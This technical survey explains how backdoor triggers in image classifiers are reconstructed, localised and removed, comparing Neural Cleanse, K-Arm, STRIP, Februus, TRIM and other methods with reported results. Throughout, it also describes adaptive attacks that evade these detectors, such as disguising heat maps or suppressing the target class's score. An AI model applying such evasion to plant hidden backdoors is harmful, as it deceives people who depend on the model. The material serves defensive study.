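Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They had backdoored four of the models themselves with the BadNets method, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons, and their triggers covered 7% of the image. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. In four of the backdoored models, Neural Cleanse flagged only the true target class. In the other two, it also flagged harmless classes, one in a face model from the earlier attack and 23 in a model that recognises 1,283 people.

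The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the originals, with success rates above 97.5%. In the four BadNets models, they appeared in the same place as the originals and were somewhat smaller, because the size penalty removes pixels that the backdoor does not need. The digit model's 16-pixel square was reconstructed with a mask size of 12, and the traffic-sign model's with 14.7. In the other two models, the reconstructed trigger was in a different place and less than a sixth of the original's size, so reconstruction does not always reveal the trigger the attacker planted.

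Six models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result shows why small patches suit the method. The patch has the same pixels in the same place on every image, so a single mask and pattern can describe it exactly. It is also much smaller than the change an ordinary class requires. GRASP, a TrojAI study described by Reese and colleagues, found that a backdoored model's output often changes only slowly around triggered inputs. A nearly correct trigger then works nearly as well as the exact one, which may make it easier for gradient descent to find a working trigger.

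Even so, the search can fail on an ordinary patch. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change improves the trigger even though a much better one exists.

### What breaks it

**Large triggers.** Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32×32 traffic signs. Once it grew beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, its mask was no smaller than those of harmless classes and the index fell below 2. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the model with 1,283 faces. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, because a harmless class tends to need a larger change when it has many others to override. They still detected squares with a more complicated pattern of random colours in all four models they tried.

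The formula for x′ applies one fixed pattern to every image, so it cannot describe a warp, or a colour filter, which changes each pixel according to its original value. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports detection rates for Neural Cleanse on four kinds of classifier, taken mostly from an earlier paper. Neural Cleanse detected 75% to 100% of models with patch triggers and 68% to 100% of those with blended triggers, but only 13% to 51% of those with filter triggers. A blended trigger adds the same faint pattern across the whole of every image, so a mask with fractional values can still capture part of it.

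**Several target classes.** An attacker can plant a separate trigger for each of several classes. In the example above, suppose classes 0, 2 and 4 also had masks of 8, 9 and 10. The median would fall to 46.5 and the MAD would rise to 12.5, so the index for class 7 would drop from 5.2 to 2.1. In Wang and colleagues' tests, detection worked on digits with up to three of the ten classes targeted, and became very difficult on traffic signs with more than eight of the 43 targeted. The searches still found the correct triggers and only the comparison between classes failed, so a defender who inspected every mask by eye could still notice the triggers.

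Each search returns only one trigger per class, even if the class has several. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in nine positions, all leading to the same class, one run found only one. They had to alternate between finding a trigger and training the network to ignore it. After three rounds, the success rate of all nine was below 5%.

**Source-specific triggers.** A trigger that turns only 1s into 7s leaves the loss high on every other digit, so a search over all digits is unlikely to settle on it. The defender must search separately for each pair of source and target classes, as Wang and colleagues did successfully for one digit model. Popovic and colleagues give detection rates of 0% to 23% for patches that work on one source class when the method is not changed in this way.

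Searching every pair of source and target classes takes 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. Even one search per class took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 faces, at 14.6 seconds per class, and Wang and colleagues estimate up to 17 days for their largest models. They proposed stopping all searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most promising classes, plus a random 100 to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for the face model to 1.3 hours and still found the target. But the target may look unpromising at first, and *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that the shortcut classified only 58% of models correctly on average in TrojAI's first four rounds.

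### TABOR: penalties for shape and location

The size penalty counts pixels regardless of their position. Nine scattered pixels receive the same penalty as a 3×3 square, although an attacker with a sticker can only produce the square. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined the wrong triggers that such searches return. Some were scattered or too large, some covered the object, and some contained the real trigger along with irrelevant pixels. TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults.

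For scatter, it adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values:

s(m) = Σ (m(i, j) − m(i, j+1))² + Σ (m(i, j) − m(i+1, j))².

A 3×3 square away from the image's edge has 12 places where a 1 meets a 0, so s is 12. Nine separate pixels have four each, so s is 36. The search now favours the square even though both masks have size 9. A similar term discourages stray colour outside the mask.

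TABOR also penalises triggers that cover the parts of an image needed to classify it. It blanks out the masked region and requires the network to still assign the image its original class. A patch in the corner of a stop sign passes, but one that hides the word "stop" probably fails. The last penalty requires the trigger alone, on an otherwise blank image, to produce the target class, which removes pixels that contribute nothing. The outlier test then uses a score that combines size, smoothness and performance on these checks, instead of mask size alone.

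Guo and colleagues measured how well the reconstructed triggers overlapped the real ones, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. They planted squares and Firefox logos of several sizes in the corners of traffic-sign images. Across the 20 backdoored models, TABOR averaged 0.64 and Neural Cleanse 0.45, and TABOR scored higher on 18. On larger ImageNet photographs, TABOR also averaged 0.64 for squares but only 0.21 for logos.

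The gain depends on assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only simple shapes and common symbols in a corner. An attacker who knows this can put the patch in the middle of the image, where the location penalty makes it harder to find.

### K-Arm: deciding which classes to search

K-Arm, the method of Shen and colleagues, aims to reduce the computation needed for scanning. It is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. K-Arm treats each possible backdoor as one of these machines, or arms. For a model with N classes, there are N arms for triggers that work on all images and N(N − 1) for source-specific ones, or N² in total.

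K-Arm first runs two short rounds of search on every arm. It then works on one arm at a time. In 70% of rounds, it picks the arm with the highest value of

(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + β / current mask size,

where β is a constant. The first part rewards arms whose masks have shrunk quickly, and the second, which dominates later, rewards small masks. In the other 30% of rounds, it picks an arm at random, so a slow starter is never excluded for good. This matters because the target class had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of backdoored models after the first two rounds. The share eventually rose to about 90%, which still left about one model in ten where the target never stood out.

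Two additions make K-Arm faster and more accurate. The first discards unpromising arms before any search starts. Training on poisoned images tends to raise the target class's score even on clean images, so K-Arm keeps only classes that often score near the top. For a network with 1,000 classes, this left 20 candidates for all-image triggers.

The second addition checks whether a source-specific trigger is symmetric. If two road signs look alike, a small change can turn either into the other. A planted trigger usually works in one direction only, so K-Arm runs the search both ways and gives less weight to pairs where both directions are easy. To make the final decision, K-Arm compares the smallest mask with a fixed size, 300 for TrojAI's models, instead of using an outlier test.

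Shen and colleagues compared the methods on 3,231 models from TrojAI's first four rounds, leaving out those with filter triggers. The table gives the share of models classified correctly and the average time per model.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 624 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| TABOR | 80%, 1,142 s | 55%, over 32,000 s | 60%, over 30,000 s | 60%, over 35,000 s |
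| K-Arm | 90%, 276 s | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

In rounds 2 to 4, where about half the models had backdoors, TABOR's accuracy was little better than guessing. Shen and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, which arise because an exhaustive search examines harmless classes so thoroughly that it finds small natural features that act like triggers. The symmetry check raised K-Arm's average accuracy in these rounds from 78% to 89%.

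An attacker can exploit the step that discards arms. Shen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with an extra penalty that kept the target class's score low on clean images. K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 70% at one penalty strength and to 40% at a higher one. The models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to 71% and 66% respectively, which a buyer who tests the model would probably notice.

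### Searching among the network's features

TABOR and K-Arm still look for a fixed pattern of pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE, which looks for the trigger's effect inside the network. (This is a different Wang from the one behind Neural Cleanse.) A warping trigger changes different pixels in each image, but the backdoored network has to assign all the warped images to the same class. In backdoored networks, the researchers found a small group of neurons that took nearly the same values on most triggered images, whatever else the image showed.

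FeatureRE splits the network into a first part A, which outputs the features, and a second part B, which classifies them. The search then has three steps, which it repeats:

1. A small image-to-image network F alters each clean image. F takes the place of the mask and pattern, so it can learn a filter or a warp as well as a patch.
2. A mask m selects at most about 5% of the features. The values that A gives these features on the altered images, averaged over the images, form a feature pattern q.
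3. The method inserts q into the features a of clean images and adjusts F and m to lower ℓ(t, B((1 − m) · a + m · q)).

Limits on F keep the altered images close to the originals and the selected features similar across images. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the feature pattern makes the model classify more than 80% of images as class t.

The researchers tested FeatureRE on CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger. It classified 98% of models correctly for patches, 93% for filters, 93% for warps and 95% for input-specific triggers. K-Arm classified 100% correctly for patches, but 50% for filters, 73% for warps and 55% for input-specific triggers. Filters were outside the scope Shen and colleagues set for K-Arm, so its result there is unsurprising. For a defender concerned only with patches, FeatureRE's more complicated search brought no benefit in this test.

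An attacker who knows the method can train the network to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones. This reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%. It also lowered the network's clean accuracy by seven percentage points and the attack's success rate by six.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extended the search to several input spaces. Their formula is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · p),

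where φ converts an image into another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ changes nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. For a filter or a warp, a suitable φ makes the trigger simple again, so that a small mask can describe it. UNICORN learns φ and its inverse with two neural networks while it searches for m and p. It also requires a small set of internal features to force the target class even when the remaining features come from a different image.

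On one CIFAR-10 architecture, triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse succeeded 92% of the time for a patch and 62% for a warp, while UNICORN's succeeded more than 99% of the time for both. UNICORN's triggers had an average success rate of 95.6% across all the models and attacks tested, a figure Reese and colleagues cite when they call the method robust.

But these success rates come from models already known to have backdoors, so they do not measure the false-alarm rate. A search with more freedom can also find more ways to fool a clean network. In FeatureRE's tests, letting F alter images more reduced the number of missed backdoored models from one in 20 to none, but raised the number of clean models wrongly flagged from one in 20 to three.

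### BTI-DBF: separating ordinary features first

BTI-DBF, published in 2024, starts from what the defender can observe, which is how the network handles clean images. *BAN* (2024) describes its two steps. The first looks for a feature mask m that minimises

ℓ(y, B(m · a)) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · a)),

where a is the features of a clean image and y its correct class. The selected features should be enough to classify the image, and the remaining ones should be useless for this, which makes them suspects for the backdoor. The second step trains a generator to alter images so that the ordinary features change little and the suspect ones change a lot. Neither step names a target class. If there is a backdoor, the altered images should collect in one class and reveal it.

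The formula in the first step doesn't limit the mask. *BAN* points out that the easiest way to lower the total is therefore to select nearly every feature, which leaves almost none to treat as suspicious. Its improved version adds a limit on the mask.

The separation also works better for some triggers than for others. On CIFAR-10, *REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well but returned a very different pattern for a blended trigger. When *Checkerboard* (2026) tested BTI-DBF against a dense pattern over the whole image, the altered images spread almost evenly over the classes and so did not reveal the target. This is probably because a pattern that covers the whole image overlaps with the ordinary content that the first step tries to set aside, while a small patch overlaps with much less of it.

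### DeBackdoor: searching without gradients

All these searches except DeBackdoor need gradients, which require access to the model's weights. DeBackdoor needs only the model's class probabilities and a few dozen clean images. The defender chooses a template, such as a patch of limited size, and the method starts from a random trigger that fits it. At each step, it changes one of the trigger's pixels, its position or its shape, and measures whether the new trigger works better.

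The attack success rate is a poor guide for such small steps. If a change raises the probability of a 7 from 10% to 40% while another class stays at 50%, the image still does not count as a success. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version, the average over images of

1 / (1 + e^(−kδ)),

where δ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and k controls the smoothing. In this example, δ rises from −0.4 to −0.1, so the score improves and the search can build on the change.

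DeBackdoor uses simulated annealing, which helps the search leave a local minimum. It always accepts a change that improves the trigger. It also accepts many changes for the worse early on, but almost none later. On one graphics processor, a run of 10,000 steps took about a minute per class for CIFAR-10 models. If the best trigger scores above 95%, DeBackdoor reports a backdoor. It judges each class separately, so several target classes do not hide one another as they do in Neural Cleanse's outlier test.

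In Popovic and colleagues' tests on four kinds of classifier, DeBackdoor detected every model backdoored with an ordinary patch and raised no false alarms. When the patch worked on only one source class, DeBackdoor detected 88% to 100% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean ones. To find these source-specific triggers, the defender has to run a separate search for each source class.

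Large patches still make it hard for DeBackdoor to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In a public competition's models, some patches covered 10×10 pixels of a 28×28 digit image, which is enough to redraw the digit. DeBackdoor therefore found working triggers in clean models too, and its AUC was 0.9, compared with 1.0 on the other image sets. The method can also miss a trigger that fits none of the defender's templates.

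Popovic and colleagues point out that simulated annealing is guaranteed to find the best trigger if it runs long enough. This guarantee has little bearing on an actual scan, because 10,000 steps cover only a tiny fraction of even the possible 3×3 patches.

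## How can a trigger be located in a single input?

Trigger inversion starts from the model and must search an enormous family of triggers. Trigger localisation is a smaller problem, because an attacker who uses a backdoor must submit an image that contains the trigger. Given one suspicious image, such as a stop sign that the network has classified as a speed limit sign, the defender looks for the region, if any, that controls the prediction.

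Speed and false alarms matter more when checking each input than when checking a model before deployment. A model scan can take hours, but a check on every input has to finish in seconds or milliseconds. A false-alarm rate of 1% means 100 false alarms for every 10,000 clean images.

### Transplanting the suspicious region

An ordinary region can decide an image's class, as the word "stop" may do on a stop sign. A patch trigger is unusual because it also decides the class of other images when pasted onto them. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) bases its test on this difference.

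SentiNet first finds the region with Grad-CAM, a standard method for showing which parts of an image raised the score of a class. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier outputs a set of coarse grids A_k, each of which records where in the image some feature occurs. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the logit of the class responds to each grid, averages this over the grid's cells to get a weight α_k, and forms the heat map

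max(0, Σ α_k · A_k).

SentiNet keeps the area where the heat map exceeds 15% of its maximum. This area often includes part of the real object, so SentiNet also cuts the image into segments, classifies each one separately, and picks the two most confident classes other than the original prediction. It then subtracts the heat-map areas for these classes from the first area.

The backdoored network classifies a handwritten 3 with the white square in its bottom right corner as a 7. The heat map for 7 might cover the corner and part of the digit. The network classifies a segment without the corner as a 3, and the heat map for 3 covers the digit's strokes, so subtracting it from the heat map for 7 leaves only the corner. If the grid has 7×7 cells, each cell corresponds to 4×4 pixels, and the remaining region has about 16 pixels, nine of which are the trigger.

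SentiNet pastes this region onto 100 clean images and counts how many the network now classifies as a 7. It then fills the same region with random noise, pastes that onto the 100 images, and records the network's average confidence in whatever class it picks. The results might look like this for the stamped 3 and two ordinary digits:

| Image | Region | Pasted images given the same class | Average confidence with noise |
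|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped 3, classified as 7 | Corner, 16 pixels | 99 of 100 | 97% |
| Ordinary 7 | Whole digit, 190 pixels | 85 of 100 | 45% |
| Ordinary 3 | Upper curve, 60 pixels | 20 of 100 | 80% |

The ordinary 7 also converts most images, because the pasted digit covers the one underneath. But noise of the same size hides the digits too, so the network's confidence collapses. The corner converts nearly every image while hiding almost nothing, which only a trigger or something very like one can do. SentiNet sets the boundary without needing an example of a trigger. It runs the test on clean images and fits a curve along the highest confidence at each count, then flags any image that lies well above the curve.

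On a face-recognition network with a published backdoor, the trigger worked on 368 of 400 images. SentiNet flagged 365 of these and one of 400 clean images. It did worse on a road-sign network from the BadNets research, catching 114 of 134 successful attacks and flagging 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to a coarser heat map, which brings unrelated parts of the sign into the region SentiNet selects.

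SentiNet also detected 333 of 338 successful attacks with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes an untampered network classify almost anything as a toaster. So an alarm does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

### Cutting the region out and filling it in

SentiNet rejects suspicious images, which is little help to a car that has to react to a road sign. Chou and colleagues also estimate that SentiNet takes 2.5 seconds per image. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) avoids both problems by treating every image as if it carried a trigger.

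Februus computes the Grad-CAM heat map for the predicted class and replaces the hottest region with a neutral-coloured box. A second network fills in the box, and the original classifier then classifies the result. Without the filling step, accuracy falls by up to ten percentage points. The filling network is trained on clean images with randomly placed holes, which need no labels. The defender sets the heat threshold once for each task, choosing the largest removal that lowers accuracy on held-out images by less than two points.

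| Images | Attack success rate, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 0.25% | 90.8% → 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100% → 0% | 96.8% → 95.1% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% → 0.12% | 97.0% → 95.6% |
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 91.9% → 91.8% |

The process took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image. Doan and colleagues reported a time of 23.3 seconds for SentiNet on the same task, about nine times its developers' estimate.

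Large triggers damage the filled-in image more than they help the attacker. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, the attack success rate after Februus was only 1.9%, but accuracy fell to 80.6% because the filling network had to generate a quarter of the sign. *TrustVLA* (2026), which applies the same idea to robots that act on camera images, notes that even a defender who knows exactly where the trigger is can fail, because filling in the region may alter something the robot needs to see.

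Source-specific triggers were harder to remove. Doan and colleagues planted one that worked on 50 of the 170 people in the face model. Februus reduced its success rate from 98% to 15%, and they could lower it further only by reducing accuracy.

### Raising an alarm without a location

A defender can also recognise a triggered image without finding the trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with clean images, one at a time, and looks at the network's predictions. A 3 blended with an 8 is ambiguous, so the network should classify it with low confidence. If the 3 carries the white square, the network should classify every blend as a 7 with high confidence.

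STRIP measures this with entropy, which is 0 when the network is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. For N blends, the score is

H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i p(n, i) · log₂ p(n, i),

where p(n, i) is the probability that the network gives to class i on blend n. If every blend gets 99.9% for 7 and 0.1% for one other digit, H is 0.011. A blend that gets 60% for 3 and 40% for 8 contributes 0.97. The defender computes H for clean images, decides what share of them to reject wrongly, and sets the threshold accordingly.

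Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a trigger nearly identical to the running example, a nine-pixel square in the bottom right corner with 7 as the target class. With a threshold meant to reject 1% of clean digits, STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered ones. Rejecting 3% reduced the misses to 0.75%. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each test.

The weaker result on digits may come from the formula for H, which measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not whether its predictions agree across blends. If the network confidently classified one blend as a 5 and the next as a 0, H would be low even though the predictions differed. Clean digits had an average H of only 0.196, compared with about 1 for clean CIFAR-10 images.

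STRIP can handle a trigger that covers the whole image because it does not search for a region. When Gao and colleagues blended a faint Hello Kitty picture over the entire image, STRIP separated clean from triggered images perfectly. But when STRIP flags an image, the defender gets no patch to remove or to test on other images. STRIP also fails on source-specific triggers, probably because blending a 1 with an 8 leaves too little of the 1 to activate a trigger that works only on 1s.

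An attacker can also train the network to be unsure about triggered blends. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the scores of clean images rose above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, which a defender would notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method meant to avoid this anomaly by matching the scores of clean and triggered images.

### Locating a trigger with queries alone

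SentiNet and Februus need the model's weights to compute the heat map. TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) introduced in *Beyond Small Patches*, needs only the model's predictions and no clean images. It replaces the heat map with an experiment on each region:

1. A public segmentation model, Segment Anything, divides the image into regions.
2. TRIM discards regions that cover more than 25% of the image, which are probably the main object or the background. It also compares each remaining region with those from earlier images, and reuses the earlier verdict if the two are very similar.
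3. It fills in the remaining regions one at a time. For large images it uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and for small ones a simple method that spreads the surrounding colours inward.
4. It submits each altered image to the classifier and flags the region if the predicted class changes. Finally, it fills in all flagged regions of the original image together and classifies the result.

In the example of the stamped 3, filling in the white square changes the prediction from 7 to 3, so TRIM flags the square.

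Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the average success rate fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. The 78.5% average includes an attack that succeeded only 10.5% of the time before any defence. TRIM's loss of about five or six points of clean accuracy is much larger than Februus's, though the two used different networks and Februus has far more access.

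TRIM can also be slow. One Stable Diffusion run takes 5.87 seconds, and an ImageNet-10 photograph has around 50 candidate regions, so filling them in one after another would take about five minutes. With verdicts reused, only 28% of regions still needed filling in after 1,000 images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report about seven seconds per image in their parameter tests, which is enough time for only one diffusion run. The simple filling method takes 0.02 seconds per region.

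### Objects that decide the class legitimately

Removing a dog's head from a photograph may change the predicted class, just as removing a trigger would. TRIM's main protection against this is the 25% limit, which works only if the decisive object is large. In one test on ImageNet-10, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied the proportion of candidate regions that TRIM selects for removal. Clean accuracy was 78.5% at a setting of 0.15, almost the same as without a defence, but fell to 38.2% at 0.50. An attacker who knows the limit also knows how large a patch has to be for TRIM to ignore it.

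SentiNet's transplant test handles small decisive objects better, because a dog's head pasted into the corner of a street scene seldom makes the network classify the scene as a dog. It has trouble with large objects, because a big enough picture of a real toaster makes the network output "toaster" just as the adversarial patch does. Chou and colleagues ask what should count as an attack in that case. They also found that partly transparent patches covering more than 35% of the image could pass the test while still causing misclassification about 90% of the time.

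### Triggers without a single location

A blended or warped trigger affects the whole image, so there is no region to cut out. *IDEA* (2026) looks for triggers in the screenshots that AI agents use to operate a computer. When it correctly raised an alarm, the centre of the region it picked lay inside the trigger on 86% of screenshots with a patch and 99% of those with a pop-up, but only 49% of those with typed text. When the trigger was a pattern blended over the whole screen, any region counted as a hit, so a hit gave no information about location. Even for pop-ups, the region never matched the trigger's extent well, so it could show an operator where to look but could not serve as a mask.

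TRIM reduced the success rate of a blended trigger to about 6% on both image sets. But Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that the triggers in that experiment were 3×3 pixels, so the blended one was apparently a faint patch. Input-specific triggers still succeeded 16% of the time after TRIM.

TRIM can miss separate patches when each is enough to produce the same class. If an image carries two white squares and either one makes the model predict a 7, filling in only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so TRIM flags neither. TRIM did reduce the success rate of a two-trigger attack from 92% to 3%, but in an example that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe, the two triggers led to different classes, so removing the stronger one changed the prediction. SentiNet and Februus handle several patches better because they cut out all the hot areas at once. Februus reduced the success rate of a trigger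 made of several pieces from 100% to 0.3%.

### Attacks that steer the heat map

SentiNet and Februus both test whether an attacker can fool Grad-CAM. For SentiNet, Chou and colleagues designed adversarial patches to hijack an untampered network while staying out of Grad-CAM's heat map. At best, about 10% of attempts achieved both. For Februus, Doan and colleagues trained a backdoored network with a penalty on the heat produced by images containing the trigger. A strong penalty lowered both accuracy and attack success, and the network's average confidence fell below 20%, which would warn a defender.

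Heat maps are easier to fool than these results suggest. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose heat map for an image changes little when the trigger is added. The attack lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 91.2%, and the trigger worked almost every time. SentiNet's region overlapped the trigger by 65% with an ordinary backdoor and by practically zero with this one. A classifier trained on SentiNet's two measurements could tell triggered from clean images at least 97% of the time for the ordinary backdoor, but at most 66.4% of the time for the disguised one, where guessing gives 50%. The attack also defeated Februus.

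Chou and colleagues' attacker could change only the patch, but this one trained the network. Anyone who plants a backdoor through training has that power, so a defender with a downloaded model should not rely on a single heat map. Comparing several explanation methods may help, because a network trained to fool one usually did not fool the others. An attacker could try to fool several at once, but the researchers did not test this.

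A trigger hidden from the heat map still has the same effect on the prediction, so covering the white square should still make the network classify the digit as a 3 again. TRIM's experiments on regions therefore do not depend on the heat map, but they do require the segmentation model to propose the right region. Covering every possible position in turn removes this requirement and can support a proof about an individual prediction.

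## Is the reconstructed trigger the one the attacker planted?

Suppose a search finds a nine-pixel pattern that makes the digit classifier label 95% of digits as 7. We cannot conclude from the success rate alone that somebody planted this weakness, or that the pattern is the trigger they used.

### Patterns that work on clean networks

A single pattern can fool an untampered network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one small change v that alters the predicted class of most images when added to them. It has to satisfy two conditions:

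‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ‖v‖ is the size of the change, ξ is the largest size allowed, f(x) is the class the network predicts for image x, and δ is the share of images on which v may fail. The search starts with v at zero and goes through a set of images. Whenever v fails to change an image's class, the search adds the smallest further change that succeeds, then shrinks v if it has grown beyond ξ. It stops when v works on enough images.

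For each of six ImageNet networks, a search found one perturbation that changed each pixel by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. These perturbations altered the prediction for 78% to 94% of images that the search had not used. The search had no target class, but the network examined most closely mostly assigned the altered images to a few dominant classes. Running the search with the images in a different order produced a very different perturbation, so a network has many of them.

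Clean networks are vulnerable to patches as well as to universal perturbations, which cover the whole image and so resemble faint blended triggers more than patches. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 normally trained models and searched them for the kinds of trigger used in 20 published attacks. They found 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.8% of validation images to a single class.

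Tao and colleagues tried only five or six target classes on each of 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, yet the best patch for each network succeeded 88% of the time on average. On 11 of the networks, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. A defender who treats any trigger above 90% as proof of tampering would wrongly accuse the suppliers of those 11 networks.

TrojAI's testers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied the same problem on the programme's own models. They preferred the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent. Reese and colleagues describe two parts to the work.

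For the first part, the laboratory took each team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The laboratory then compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups, each containing the same number of models. In two rounds, the wrongly flagged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs to make a network harder to fool). In one of these rounds, half of them had also been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. But neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings were not wrongly flagged.

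In the second part, the laboratory searched for working patches on the road-sign classifiers of round 11, both clean and backdoored. It tried three sizes of patch, on the sign or in a corner of the background, and ran each search five times per model. Large patches worked well on almost every model. Small patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign most closely matched the planted triggers, and with these, only backdoored models had a long tail of high success rates.

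Many of the patches in this tail reproduced the planted backdoor. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches sent its images to that trigger's target class. Most of these patches looked like the planted trigger, but one patch on the sign had the same effect as a planted colour filter. Clean and backdoored models gave similar results once all patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger were removed. None of the remaining small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

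The laboratory concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to be distorting TrojAI's scores. The evidence is limited, because round 11 had only one wrongly flagged model among its 108 clean ones, so the patch experiment could not show whether wrongly flagged models have stronger natural trojans. The gap between 80% and nearly 100% may not hold elsewhere, since Tao and colleagues found stronger patches on many clean networks. TrojAI's models were probably harder to fool because some had adversarial training and their images included effects such as rain and fog.

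### One backdoor, many triggers

Even when an attacker has planted a backdoor, the search may return a different pattern that also activates it. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a single 3×3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and repeated the search from different random starting points. They found that the network had learned to respond to a continuous range of 3×3 patterns, many of which worked better than the planted trigger.

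Retraining a network to ignore a reconstructed trigger may not stop the original from working, because the two can differ. For each of 51 black-and-white triggers, Qiao and colleagues retrained the backdoored network to ignore one reconstructed pattern. The original trigger then still worked between 2.4% and 51.4% of the time, depending on the trigger.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found triggers other than the one the attacker planted. They put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and averaged the classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. Adversarial examples for this smoothed classifier often contained conspicuous spots of colour. A person then cropped out one of these spots, or made a plain patch in its colour, and tried it on the original classifier. On a five-class ImageNet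 model, the best alternative looked very different from the planted trigger and succeeded more often, 89.2% of the time compared with 72.6%.

Sun and colleagues also ran the procedure on clean classifiers, where it failed. In a small study with TrojAI models, people new to backdoors made patches that succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored models but only 6% on clean ones. This need not contradict the results of Tao and colleagues, whose search optimised every pixel of the patch, while Sun and colleagues' participants made patches only by cropping or by copying a colour. How easily a trigger can be found may therefore be better evidence of tampering than whether a thorough search can find one.

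Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that alternative triggers are inevitable. Their explanation is that a network reduces an image to a much shorter list of features, so many different images must produce similar features. Poisoned training teaches the last layer to assign a region of feature space to the target class. Any change to an image that moves its features into that region will activate the backdoor, whether or not it looks like the planted trigger.

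The first step in finding such changes is to average the features of clean images and the features of the same images with the planted trigger. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction d. In a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger is a 3×3 white square, moving clean features along d by the distance the square usually moves them raised the target class's average probability from about 7% to nearly 100%.

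The attack then adjusts an image x in small steps to increase

−ℓ(t, f(x)) + β · (h(x) · d),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class t, h(x) is the image's features, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards a prediction of t, and the second rewards movement along d. No pixel value may change by more than a fixed limit.

With a limit of 32 on the 0–255 scale, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of images in the white-square network, while the square itself succeeded on 97.3%. The attack's success rate ranged from 63% to 100% across three datasets, two architectures and four kinds of backdoor. Abad and colleagues then applied two published repair methods to CIFAR-10 networks. *BAN*'s method fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate the internal activity of a clean network.

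| Planted trigger | Original after *BAN* | New attack after *BAN* | Original after NAD | New attack after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blended picture | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Warp | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Input-specific | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs disabled the planted triggers but left the backdoors in place. Their results do not establish this, because their attack computes a new pattern for every image, as ordinary adversarial attacks do, and those also work on networks that never had a backdoor. A standard attack without the second term succeeded on 99.9% of images in the white-square network before repair, slightly more than their attack did. The researchers report no comparable attack on clean networks, so the success rates after repair could reflect a vulnerability that clean networks share.

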